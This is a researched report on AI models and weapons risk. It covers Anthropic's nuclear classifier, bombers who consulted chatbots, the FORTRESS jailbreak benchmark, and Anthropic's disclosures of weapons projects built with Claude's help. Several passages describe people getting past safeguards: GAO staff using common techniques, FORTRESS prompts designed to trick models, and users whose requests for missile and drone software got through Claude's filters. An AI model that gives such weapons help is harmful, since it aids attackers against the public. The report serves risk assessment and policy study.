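Guerra and Khlaaf see a greater danger in giving models the secrets they now lack. They criticise proposals to use generative AI to write safety documents for nuclear plants. Microsoft has said that AI used for this would need current, project-specific data. They also object to OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security, because they say it would require giving OpenAI sensitive information. A model trained on such data would memorise some of it, which attackers might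 then extract. Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies lack the expertise to decide which nuclear information is secret.

Anthropic's arrangement partly addresses this last point, since NNSA made those decisions. If a developer did train a model on sensitive nuclear data, the model could reveal it, and a classifier would then have a purpose. Guerra and Khlaaf don't think a classifier would be enough, because they hold that attackers can always get around a model's safeguards.

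The need for nuclear material also limits what the classifier can achieve. A group with a perfect weapon design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments and international inspectors guard, so terrorists would gain little from a model's help alone. A state with its own nuclear industry could gain more, but it could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier would not screen the conversation.

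### How other developers and governments handle nuclear risk

OpenAI also treats secrecy as a reason to involve the government. Its Preparedness Framework leaves nuclear and radiological weapons in its research category, but suggests that if a model appears to give meaningful help with them, one response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with US officials. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models for national security risks before release, according to Axios.

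Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have thresholds for these weapons, but somebody still has to be able to judge whether a model has reached them. For nuclear weapons, that person needs a security clearance or has to rely on public information, and readers can't tell from the thresholds alone which method a company uses.

Anthropic dropped these weapons from its main safety policy, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California transparency law, does cover radiological and nuclear threats. That framework has led to little published testing. The September 2026 system card runs to more than 200 pages and has a 16-page section on chemical and biological evaluations, but no section on nuclear or radiological ones.

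Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily do so. It is not publicly clear whether any have.

The US government has moved towards testing models in classified settings more generally. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum asking the Department of Energy and other agencies to run AI safety tests in such settings. The nuclear classifier came out seven months into President Trump's second term, although Axios had reported at the time of the memorandum that such partnerships might not survive the change of administration. By June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release if their developers agree, according to Associated Press'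 *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

In a classified setting, government staff can test the model on material that the developer's own employees may not see. For nuclear work, this requires computers approved to hold Restricted Data. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for such data with Amazon Web Services. The agency presented the system as part of a general modernisation of its computing, but it might also make commercial models easier to use with the data.

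Only some results of classified tests become public. The Associated Press story was about tests in which an Anthropic model, Mythos, found weaknesses in the government's own secret computer systems. The tests became known after Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment. Without Warner's remark, the public might not have learned of one of the year's more striking capability results. The nuclear tests may have produced results just as striking, or they may have found nothing of note.

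### Radiological devices

Safety frameworks usually mention radiological weapons only alongside nuclear ones, though the two have little in common. A nuclear weapon releases energy from a chain reaction. A radiological device, such as a "dirty bomb", only spreads radioactive material, which could come from a hospital or factory. The main obstacle for an attacker is getting the material.

The usual reason for silence about nuclear tests is weaker for radiological devices, because Restricted Data concern nuclear weapons and their materials, and much of what matters about radiological devices falls outside that category. A developer could do much of the testing with outside experts, as developers already do for chemical weapons. It might still keep the details private, for the same reason that nobody publishes the details of chemical tests.

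Very little testing of this kind is public. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that the government needed to test whether AI could produce outputs posing "nuclear or radiological risks", but Anthropic's account of the classifier that followed mentions only nuclear weapons. The classifier's harmless category includes nuclear medicine, where radioactive sources are common, and the published figures do not show how the classifier would treat questions about such sources from someone who intended harm.

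Developers may neglect radiological weapons partly because a dirty bomb would probably kill few people beyond those killed by its explosion, so it may fall short of a threshold that requires thousands of casualties. However, decontaminating a city centre could be very expensive, and OpenAI's Governance Framework counts a loss of $1 billion from a single incident. Dirty bombs also belong partly to the weapons developers assess and partly to those they mostly leave out, because their explosive is a conventional weapon.

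### What outsiders can check, and whether the partnership survived

People without a clearance can follow how Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier, check that the reported percentages are consistent with each other, and look for nuclear results in each new system card. They cannot repeat the test, because Anthropic's public account includes neither the risk indicators nor the prompts, although the company offered its resources to other leading developers. Sending Claude suspicious questions would not help much either, because a refusal could come from the model's own training and the tester would not know whether the classifier had seen the conversation.

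Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since a published list of indicators would show a weapon maker which phrases to leave out. But Anthropic could publish the number of conversations flagged, the share that were false alarms and the proportion of traffic covered without revealing anything about bomb design or any other NNSA secret. It would be up to NNSA to release the most important missing fact, which is whether any Claude model gives real help towards a nuclear weapon. The agency might reasonably refuse even a one-word answer, because a "yes" would show other countries which model to use.

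The partnership's future became uncertain in 2026. On 27 February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered every US agency to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Agencies had six months to phase it out, a period that would have ended in late August. A few days after the order, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

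As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor the government has said what happened to the nuclear work. The Mythos tests show that some security agencies were still cooperating with Anthropic that spring or had done so recently, but those tests concerned computer security. The order dealt with the government's use of Anthropic's products and may not have covered officials who test a model for danger, though the Department of Energy's review was broad enough to include them.

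Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, since it already has the software and the list of indicators. Updating the list would be harder. NNSA wrote it after red teaming models from 2024 and early 2025, and Anthropic's staff can't judge for themselves which indicators to add for more capable models.

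## Bombings in which the attacker used a chatbot, and the place of explosives in AI policy

No terrorist has yet carried out a nuclear or radiological attack, according to *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank. Ordinary guns and explosives kill thousands of people in terrorist attacks every year. Since January 2025, investigators have found that several bombers and would-be bombers consulted a chatbot first.

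### What the attackers asked

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The man inside, Matthew Livelsberger, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces, had shot himself just before. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy supplies and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he asked a series of such questions the day before he rented the truck. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. He called it a "game-changer", and his department shared what it learned with other police forces,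 according to MPR News (2025).

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. This doesn't rule out that ChatGPT helped him, since public information can still help someone build a bomb. People also ask questions like some of his for innocent reasons, which makes such questions hard for a chatbot to refuse.

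Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. McMahill thought Livelsberger had probably planned something worse, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force. Livelsberger was a highly trained soldier and had ChatGPT's help, but the device he built was crude. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about whether his use of ChatGPT to plan the attack was a reason for concern.

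The bombing in Palm Springs, California, was far more destructive. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring others and wrecking the building. Officials described it as possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025). Bartkus had used an AI chat application in late January 2025 to research how to cause powerful explosions, according to an FBI affidavit summarised in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The summary does not name the application or describe its answers, so it is unclear whether it helped him.

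Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, whom he knew from online forums, sent him large amounts of chemicals for explosives, then stayed at his house for two weeks and ran experiments with him in a garage. Park arrived three days after Bartkus used the chatbot for research. Even if the chatbot's answers were good, he also had Park's help and months to practise.

In a similar case in India, a bomb killed people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, Indian investigators filed a charge sheet in May 2026 in which they reportedly accuse the main suspect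 of using both ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an improvised rocket. His reported use of YouTube suggests he could find at least some of this information without AI.

Cases kept appearing through 2026. In November, Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) covered a police raid on the flat of a "doomsday prepper", which forced the evacuation of 80 properties. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, though not all were bomb plots.

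This count is hard to interpret. So many people now use chatbots that some attackers will have consulted one even if it made no difference. But the count also leaves out people who gave up after a chatbot refused and plotters who were never caught.

### An armed group that trains its members to use AI

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied how the jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, use AI. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to dexteringram's *The handler was the app*. ADF Magazine reports Juelich's findings that the groups had specialised units and internal training for AI, and that AI helped them plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices. They used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. ICCT reports that members also used chatbots to make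 their bombs more powerful.

These groups differ from Livelsberger and Bartkus in ways that probably make a chatbot more useful. They already have weapons, money and people, and they can try an answer, report what went wrong and ask again, even after failures that would stop a lone attacker. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one faction that asked AI how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

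The interviews are limited evidence because former members described from memory how useful AI had been, and nobody measured how much it increased the damage from the bombs. But *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of Boko Haram's combat and daily operations.

### The fifth letter in CBRNE

Some researchers add explosives to CBRN as a fifth category and write CBRNE. Developers' safety frameworks mostly cover the four CBRN categories or fewer, and none of the seven large developers is known to have a capability threshold for explosives.

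Their usage policies are stricter. Anthropic's policy bans work on weapons and explosives of any kind, and in 2026 the company added classifiers for this kind of misuse. OpenAI said after the Las Vegas explosion that its models "are designed to refuse harmful instructions". None of this requires either company to test how much its model could help a bomber.

The omission of explosives from the CBRN category affects outside research too. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models with 180 pairs of prompts from an existing benchmark, some of them about explosives. The researchers also wrote 200 prompts to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. They took their categories from the industry's safety frameworks and wrote 50 for each of the four CBRN types, so none of the new prompts were devoted to explosives.

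Brobst wants developers to give conventional threats about the same importance as CBRN. In the Breaking Defense article, he notes that AI companies have spent the past year hiring CBRN specialists, and asks them to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons too. His most specific proposal is stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. He imagines militants in Africa capturing a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate and using AI to translate the manual. A filter that detects only bomb recipes would miss that request.

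### How FORTRESS scores models

The 180 borrowed prompts came from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 500 prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Of these, 65 concern explosives, compared with 47 for radiological and nuclear weapons, 37 for chemical weapons and 30 for biological weapons. Another nine concern illegal weapons.

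For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it gives instructions for a car bombing. Three AI models judge each question by majority vote. If the majority says yes to two questions out of five, the answer scores 40. The model's risk score is the average over all prompts, from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The AI judges agreed with human judges about 89% of the time.

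A model could get a perfect risk score by refusing everything, so every hostile prompt has a harmless partner on a similar topic. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of 26 models, at 14, but it also refused 22% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, refused fewer than 1% of them and had a risk score of 78.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard has newer scores. It uses a larger set of more than 1,010 prompts, including private ones, so its figures for older models differ slightly from those in the paper.

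| Model | Risk score, December 2026 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 13.0 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.4 ± 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.2 ± 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15.6 ± 1.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.7 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.3 ± 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7 ± 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 ± 2.7 |

Google has improved most, from 62 to 14 in about a year and a half. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are too close to rank with confidence, and none clearly beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three place 16th, 21st and 26th of the 96 entries, so the most capable models are not the hardest to trick.

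One of the leaderboard's scoring rules favors models that rely on filters. If a developer's filter blocks a hostile prompt, the model scores zero for harm, but if it blocks a harmless prompt, that does not count as a refusal. A model whose filter blocked every mention of explosives would therefore look both safe and helpful. The leaderboard also combines all its subjects, including fraud and scams, into one score, so a model could do badly on explosives and still rank well.

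A successor, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), still covers explosives alongside CBRN weapons. It uses 1,235 hostile tasks to test whether safeguards weaken when the language changes between English and Korean or the setting changes between the United States and South Korea.

### Why a refusal score does not measure uplift

FORTRESS tests whether a model complies with hostile requests, while uplift depends on how much the answers help. A model that can be tricked into repeating information from a library book does badly on a refusal test but gives almost no uplift. Another model could do well on the test by refusing nearly every request, yet be more dangerous because it gives expert help to the one user who gets past its safeguards.

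Knight and colleagues try to narrow this gap with yes-or-no questions written to detect help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. But nobody in the study tries to use the answers, and each test is a single message, while a real attacker can keep trying.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that GAO staff ran in spring 2026. Two of the four gave information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. GAO does not say which chatbots gave which help. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted by refusing, removing text or suspending accounts, but GAO staff got around them with common techniques and produced each plan in less than 12 hours.

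GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is the most important claim about uplift in the public evidence on explosives. GAO's staff checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Those checks are good evidence that the plans were sound on paper, but weaker evidence about what an untrained person could do with them, and GAO notes that the time needed depends partly on the user's experience.

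Other recent tests mostly measure compliance:

- The monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models, and 32% produced "genuinely usable" information, DW reported in July 2026. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a reprint of the article, turns this into a third of chatbots in its summary, but the figure is a share of requests.
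- In October the same group found that three in five models failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.
- Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, including synagogue bombings. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports.

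*Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) describes a BBC test in which licensed experts confirmed that instructions from two chatbots worked. An uplift study would need a comparison group without AI as well as expert checks of this kind. Volunteers could not build real bombs, so researchers could give them harmless stand-in tasks, as the biology trials did, and measure whether they succeeded and how long they took.

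### What stops most would-be bombers

The most likely argument for leaving explosives out of safety frameworks is that instructions are already easy to find and each attack does limited harm. The bombing cases partly support this argument. OpenAI and GAO both say the information was public, the Delhi suspect also used YouTube, and the Las Vegas explosion killed nobody.

However, bomb-making information that is easy to find can still be hard to use. A person working from public sources has to collect them, work out which are right and adapt them to the materials at hand. In 2024 there was good reason to think chatbots would do this badly. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm Shattering Threat*, judged that the benefits to terrorists in areas such as attack research appeared overstated, partly because chatbots often made things up. GAO's expert checks suggest that chatbots' unreliability is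 now a weaker safeguard.

The harm from bombings is also not always limited. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times the 50-death threshold at which a risk starts to count under OpenAI's Governance Framework. Brobst compares it with the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for which he gives a death toll of five, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. This comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training. Livelsberger had military training too, but his bomb did almost no damage.

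CSIS thinks a lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles attackers face. Many attacks fail because the attackers are under stress, inexperienced, careless about secrecy or bad at logistics, and AI cannot remove these problems. The think tank expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but adds that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a serious threat.

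Materials are less of an obstacle for bombers than for anyone who wants a nuclear weapon. The FBI said that the Palm Springs bomber had access to a "large quantity of commercially available chemical products", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Buying them leaves a trail, and the shipments are central to the case against Park. But where materials are easy to buy, preventing attacks depends more on potential attackers lacking skill, so a chatbot that supplies some of that skill matters more.

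Lack of nerve is the hardest obstacle to study because criminal cases mostly involve people who went ahead or came close. Livelsberger and Bartkus, for example, both died in their attacks and clearly did not lack nerve. Such cases provide little evidence of how many others lost their nerve, or whether an encouraging chatbot might have changed their minds.

On the present evidence, chatbots probably help lone beginners less than they help armed groups, which can test the advice and learn from failures. Most developers define their lower CBRN thresholds by how much a model helps beginners. If they used the same wording for explosives, a model could stay below the threshold and still be very useful to a group like Boko Haram.

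## Weapons projects that Anthropic found on its own platform

An AI developer can read its users' conversations, whereas Juelich had to ask former members of Boko Haram how the group used chatbots. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described six weapons projects that its investigators had found among Claude's users: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It called this a new category of misuse. The report groups a seventh case, in which an Iran-linked user gathered information for attacks on US warships, with its surveillance cases.

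Anthropic shut down all the activity in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. The weapons projects used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its higher-ranked Mythos and Fable models. In every case, at least some requests got past the safeguards.

### A rocket and missile cell in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such a vehicle travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on its way to the target. Harisi notes in *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (2026) that normally only the most advanced militaries have this technology. The rocket is the only one of the three that Anthropic reports the group testing, so the group had probably achieved much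 less than it planned.

The group already had rocket hardware and some expertise. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human engineers to develop the guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They also used Claude to tune the software and run a simulated flight.

The group then fired a guided rocket. Within hours, its members returned to ask Claude why the test had failed. Rockets can fail for reasons unrelated to software, so the apparent failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's code. The quick return is better evidence of how much the group relied on the model. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but says it saw only a limited part of the programme.

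Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, and the company eventually banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. It presumably also kept the code Claude had written.

### A drone swarm designed to choose its own targets

In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia began using Claude to build software for a swarm of kamikaze drones, which explode when they hit their targets. The team called the project DronDoc or Serafim. If the swarm had worked as designed, it would have been an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. A small language model on board would have decided whether to attack, observe or return to base. It could have selected targets, including people, and triggered the detonation without human approval.

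The team used Claude Code to write and test the core software. This included the code that coordinated the drones and steered them to their targets, and a tool for locating enemy drone operators. An arms company would probably have needed several kinds of specialist for this work.

The team had its own circuit boards and small computers, and it rented a graphics processor to train models. It trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy equipment from friendly, and it listed Russian systems as friendly. Its demonstrations repeatedly used the same strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region.

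The project got as far as running simulations and loading code onto real boards, but Anthropic does not report a test flight. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, refers to the company's "discovery of Russian drones" that choose human targets, but the company found only software for such drones. A swarm that works in a simulator might fail at the front because of jamming, smoke or bad weather. Failure could still be dangerous, because a drone with a poor image classifier may attack civilians or its own side.

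Anthropic could interfere with this project only while the team was developing it. The finished drones would have run the team's own small model, so closing a Claude account would not have stopped them.

### Work for arms industries and governments

The other four weapons cases involved people who apparently worked for governments or arms manufacturers, or sold to them. Most used Claude to do specialist or office work faster.

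A researcher in China built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. Together they formed a decision-support system that estimated what enemy air defences could detect, ranked targets and assigned jamming flights over a campaign of several days. Claude helped with everything from the radar physics to the user interface, over 12 versions. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases. Taiwan is an obvious scenario for a Chinese military researcher, so this is weak evidence of a planned attack. It is unclear whether any military unit used the software.

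Another user in China was developing a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the system's fire control, the logic that aims and times the weapon's response. The user told Claude to criticise each draft as a hostile expert would, then revised it. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software. The user wanted a Chinese defence manufacturer to approve the specification so that certification and testing could begin. Much of the time saved was therefore in paperwork, which is a large part of any arms programme.

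The third Chinese case was intelligence work. The user, who said they edited an internal defence publication and led a team of three, was studying American directed-energy weapons, which use microwaves or other beams to damage equipment. Over dozens of sessions, Claude helped the user gather public information on a microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, try to identify the supplier of a key component and write briefings for senior officials. The user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon and find ways to counter it. The material came from open and commercial sources, so Claude mainly saved analysts time. Anthropic does not say whether the user identified the supplier.

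In Russia, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with civilian and military uses, such as magnetic sensors, solar-cell wafers for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrews. Claude drafted tender documents and letters to suppliers. With browser tools, it also gathered prices for about 40 items per tender, work a clerk would otherwise have done. The manager openly said in briefings that the aim was to evade European trade controls. This project may have had the most immediate practical results of the six, because the manager said at least one order had already shipped.

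### Finding US warships

The Iran-linked user wanted recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. Claude helped build a program that collected public information on the ships' locations and compiled it into handbooks. The handbooks included the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast and a list of US personnel taken from photo captions. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in equipment used on ships.

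This work belongs to the "find" and "fix" steps of the kill chain. The data were already public, so the model mainly saved the labour of collecting and organising them. Anthropic does not connect the handbooks to any attack.

The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The naval case fits that description, since Iran's armed forces had reason to follow US warships long before AI chatbots were available.

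### How sure Anthropic is about who they were

The New York Times points out that Anthropic does not publicly name the people or organisations behind these projects. The company is more confident about the users' country and type than about their employer.

| Project | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and missiles | A cell in northern Yemen | Which organisation it served |
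| Drone swarm | Russian freelancers with ties to a regional university | Whether the state paid them |
| Electronic warfare | A defence researcher linked to Chinese institutes, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences | Whether anyone assigned the work |
| Torpedo interception | Someone associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer | Which manufacturer |
| Directed-energy intelligence | A China-based user with methods typical of a state agency | Which agency, if any |
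| Procurement | A buyer at a Moscow design bureau | Who the customers were for some orders |
| US warships | An Iran-linked user | Who wanted the handbooks |

The Yemen cell may have worked for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, points out that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi", whereas the Associated Press places the users in "Houthi-held Yemen". Harisi's headline goes further and attributes the work to "Yemeni rebels". The Houthis are the most likely sponsor, but this is an inference from geography, based on how hard it would be to test rockets on their territory without their consent.

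Whether the cell belonged to the Houthis also affects how much Claude could have added to its capabilities. The Houthis already have long-range missiles, which they developed with Iranian help. If the cell was theirs, Claude may have made them less dependent on foreign engineers without giving them a new kind of weapon, while an independent group would have gained far more.

The Russian freelancers claimed to have money from the Defence Ministry and the Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Anthropic could not verify the funding, and freelancers looking for customers might well exaggerate their state backing. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work, which supports its judgement that the team was not a state body.

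Users' descriptions of themselves are unreliable evidence. The person working on torpedo interception posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic did not believe it. Anthropic seems to have given more weight to what the Moscow buyer said about their job, though the tender documents and briefings support that account.

### How much Claude added

These cases are good evidence of demand. People doing military work in or for several countries broke Anthropic's rules to get Claude's help, and they kept using it over many drafts, versions and sessions. The model almost certainly saved them time, because writing a 200-page proposal or a dozen versions of a software suite by hand is slow.

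Uplift is harder to judge because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. The Yemen cell might have found a programmer, and the Russian freelancers might have written the code themselves more slowly. Anthropic acknowledges that the users in its four weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and hardware. Klein told Reuters that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving the software on a drone or missile (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). That comparison of older and newer models does not separate Claude's contribution from the users' own.

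In the study that accompanies its tests of targeting and drone software, Anthropic writes that its investigators found people "successfully using models for this kind of work". This is fair if success means getting useful code or documents, but none of the four development projects is known to have produced a working weapon.

These users were engineers, researchers, analysts and buyers who wanted to do more of the work they already did. Few resembled the beginners described in most developers' capability thresholds.

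The number of cases Anthropic missed is unknown. For biology, the company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It gives no similar count for weapons. Its investigators probably had the best chance of catching people who wrote openly about what they were building. The Moscow buyer's case was still difficult because each request for a quote or a list of suppliers looked routine.

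The count of six also depends on how Anthropic sorted its cases. Under cyber operations, it describes a hacking group that it links to Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. That theft could help a weapons programme as much as some of the six projects did.

The cases also don't show what happens on open-weight models, where no company can read the conversations. The Chinese electronic-warfare researcher had already connected the software to a model running on an internal network. In one of the biology cases, a platform for researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Some of the weapons developers Anthropic banned may therefore have continued elsewhere with a somewhat weaker model, so a fall in weapons work on Claude would not be good evidence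 of a fall overall.

### The new classifiers

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each project and used what it learned to inform its safeguards. It also launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Anthropic already had some concern about explosives in August 2025, when *Building safeguards for Claude* grouped high-yield explosives with CBRN weapons and said that the company tested for uplift in these areas with government and industry partners. The extension to weapons development in general is the larger change.

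The threat report gives no error rates for the new classifiers, whereas Anthropic published test results for its nuclear classifier. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for the new classifiers than for the nuclear one, because students, hobbyists and aerospace companies routinely write flight-control software.

The procurement case is even harder because a classifier that examines one message at a time has almost nothing suspicious to detect. In the biology part of its report, Anthropic concludes that it cannot reliably infer a user's intent from technical questions alone and needs to check who its users are. The same reasoning applies to weapons software, though even with identity checks, Anthropic would still have to decide which countries' arms engineers it should serve.

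### Reactions, and what other developers have disclosed

Defence journalists took the report as a warning. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, calls the cases a sign of what is to come. Basu thinks AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies" because they can see dangerous projects while people are still working on them. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often after the weapons had been used.

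Anthropic says it gave information on the naval case to government authorities and shared what it knew about the Yemen cell with public and private partners. It does not say what the recipients did with the information. In Washington, a bipartisan group of House members wanted to cancel their recess until Congress acted on AI safety, while President Trump dismissed fears of extinction and described losing the AI race to China as the greater danger. Basu presents both as part of a wider argument about AI that week, and neither was a direct reply to the weapons cases.

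John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to decide what counts as safe behaviour, and so make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). The criticism was about AI safety in general, but it applies especially to weapons, since Anthropic decided by itself which of its users' military projects to expose.

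Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the report was received, since it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The report makes the company seem vigilant, but it is hard to dismiss as advertising because Anthropic also makes the damaging admission that its product helped people develop missiles.

Other developers also publish misuse findings. Google has a tracker of attempts to copy AI models' abilities, and in February 2026 OpenAI blocked accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian pro-war Telegram channel. Neither disclosure is about weapons development. The New York Times compares some of Anthropic's surveillance cases with earlier disclosures by other AI companies, but it attributes to Anthropic the claim that weapons software is a new kind of abuse, so "new" may mean only that Anthropic had not reported it before.

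Other companies' models have also been useful to people with weapons, including Boko Haram. Anthropic says it alerted other AI companies when it found weapons developers also using their platforms. Those companies may have information missing from some of these cases, including what the users did after Claude refused.

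## Anthropic's tests of targeting and drone software

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published the misuse cases and a study of how well AI models do military and intelligence work without a human partner. The people in the misuse cases brought their own expertise and hardware, so those cases don't show how much a model could do alone.

Three of the study's six tests involve finding people, and three involve writing software for small drones. Anthropic ran them on four of its own models and on open-weight models from China, mainly Moonshot's Kimi K3. Among the Claude models, the Mythos class ranks highest, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. Anthropic gives no results for OpenAI's or Google's models.

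### Linking accounts to one person

Intelligence agencies employ specialists called targeters, who identify people and work out where to find them. Anthropic argues that the cost of this work protects people more than secrecy does. Plenty of revealing data is online or for sale, but few organisations can pay analysts to go through it.

To test part of this work, Anthropic used a model to write social media content for fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The invented people had accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The tested models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into targets, close associates and bystanders. The 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) differed in the number of accounts and in how much evidence connected them.

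Anthropic scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right (precision) with the share of the right answers that it found (recall). Suppose 16 pairs of accounts belong together, and a model proposes ten pairs, of which eight are right. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%, so its F1 is about 0.62. A model can't get a high F1 by guessing wildly or by naming only the pair it is surest of.

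Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented people hid their identities better. It sorted people as well as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did.

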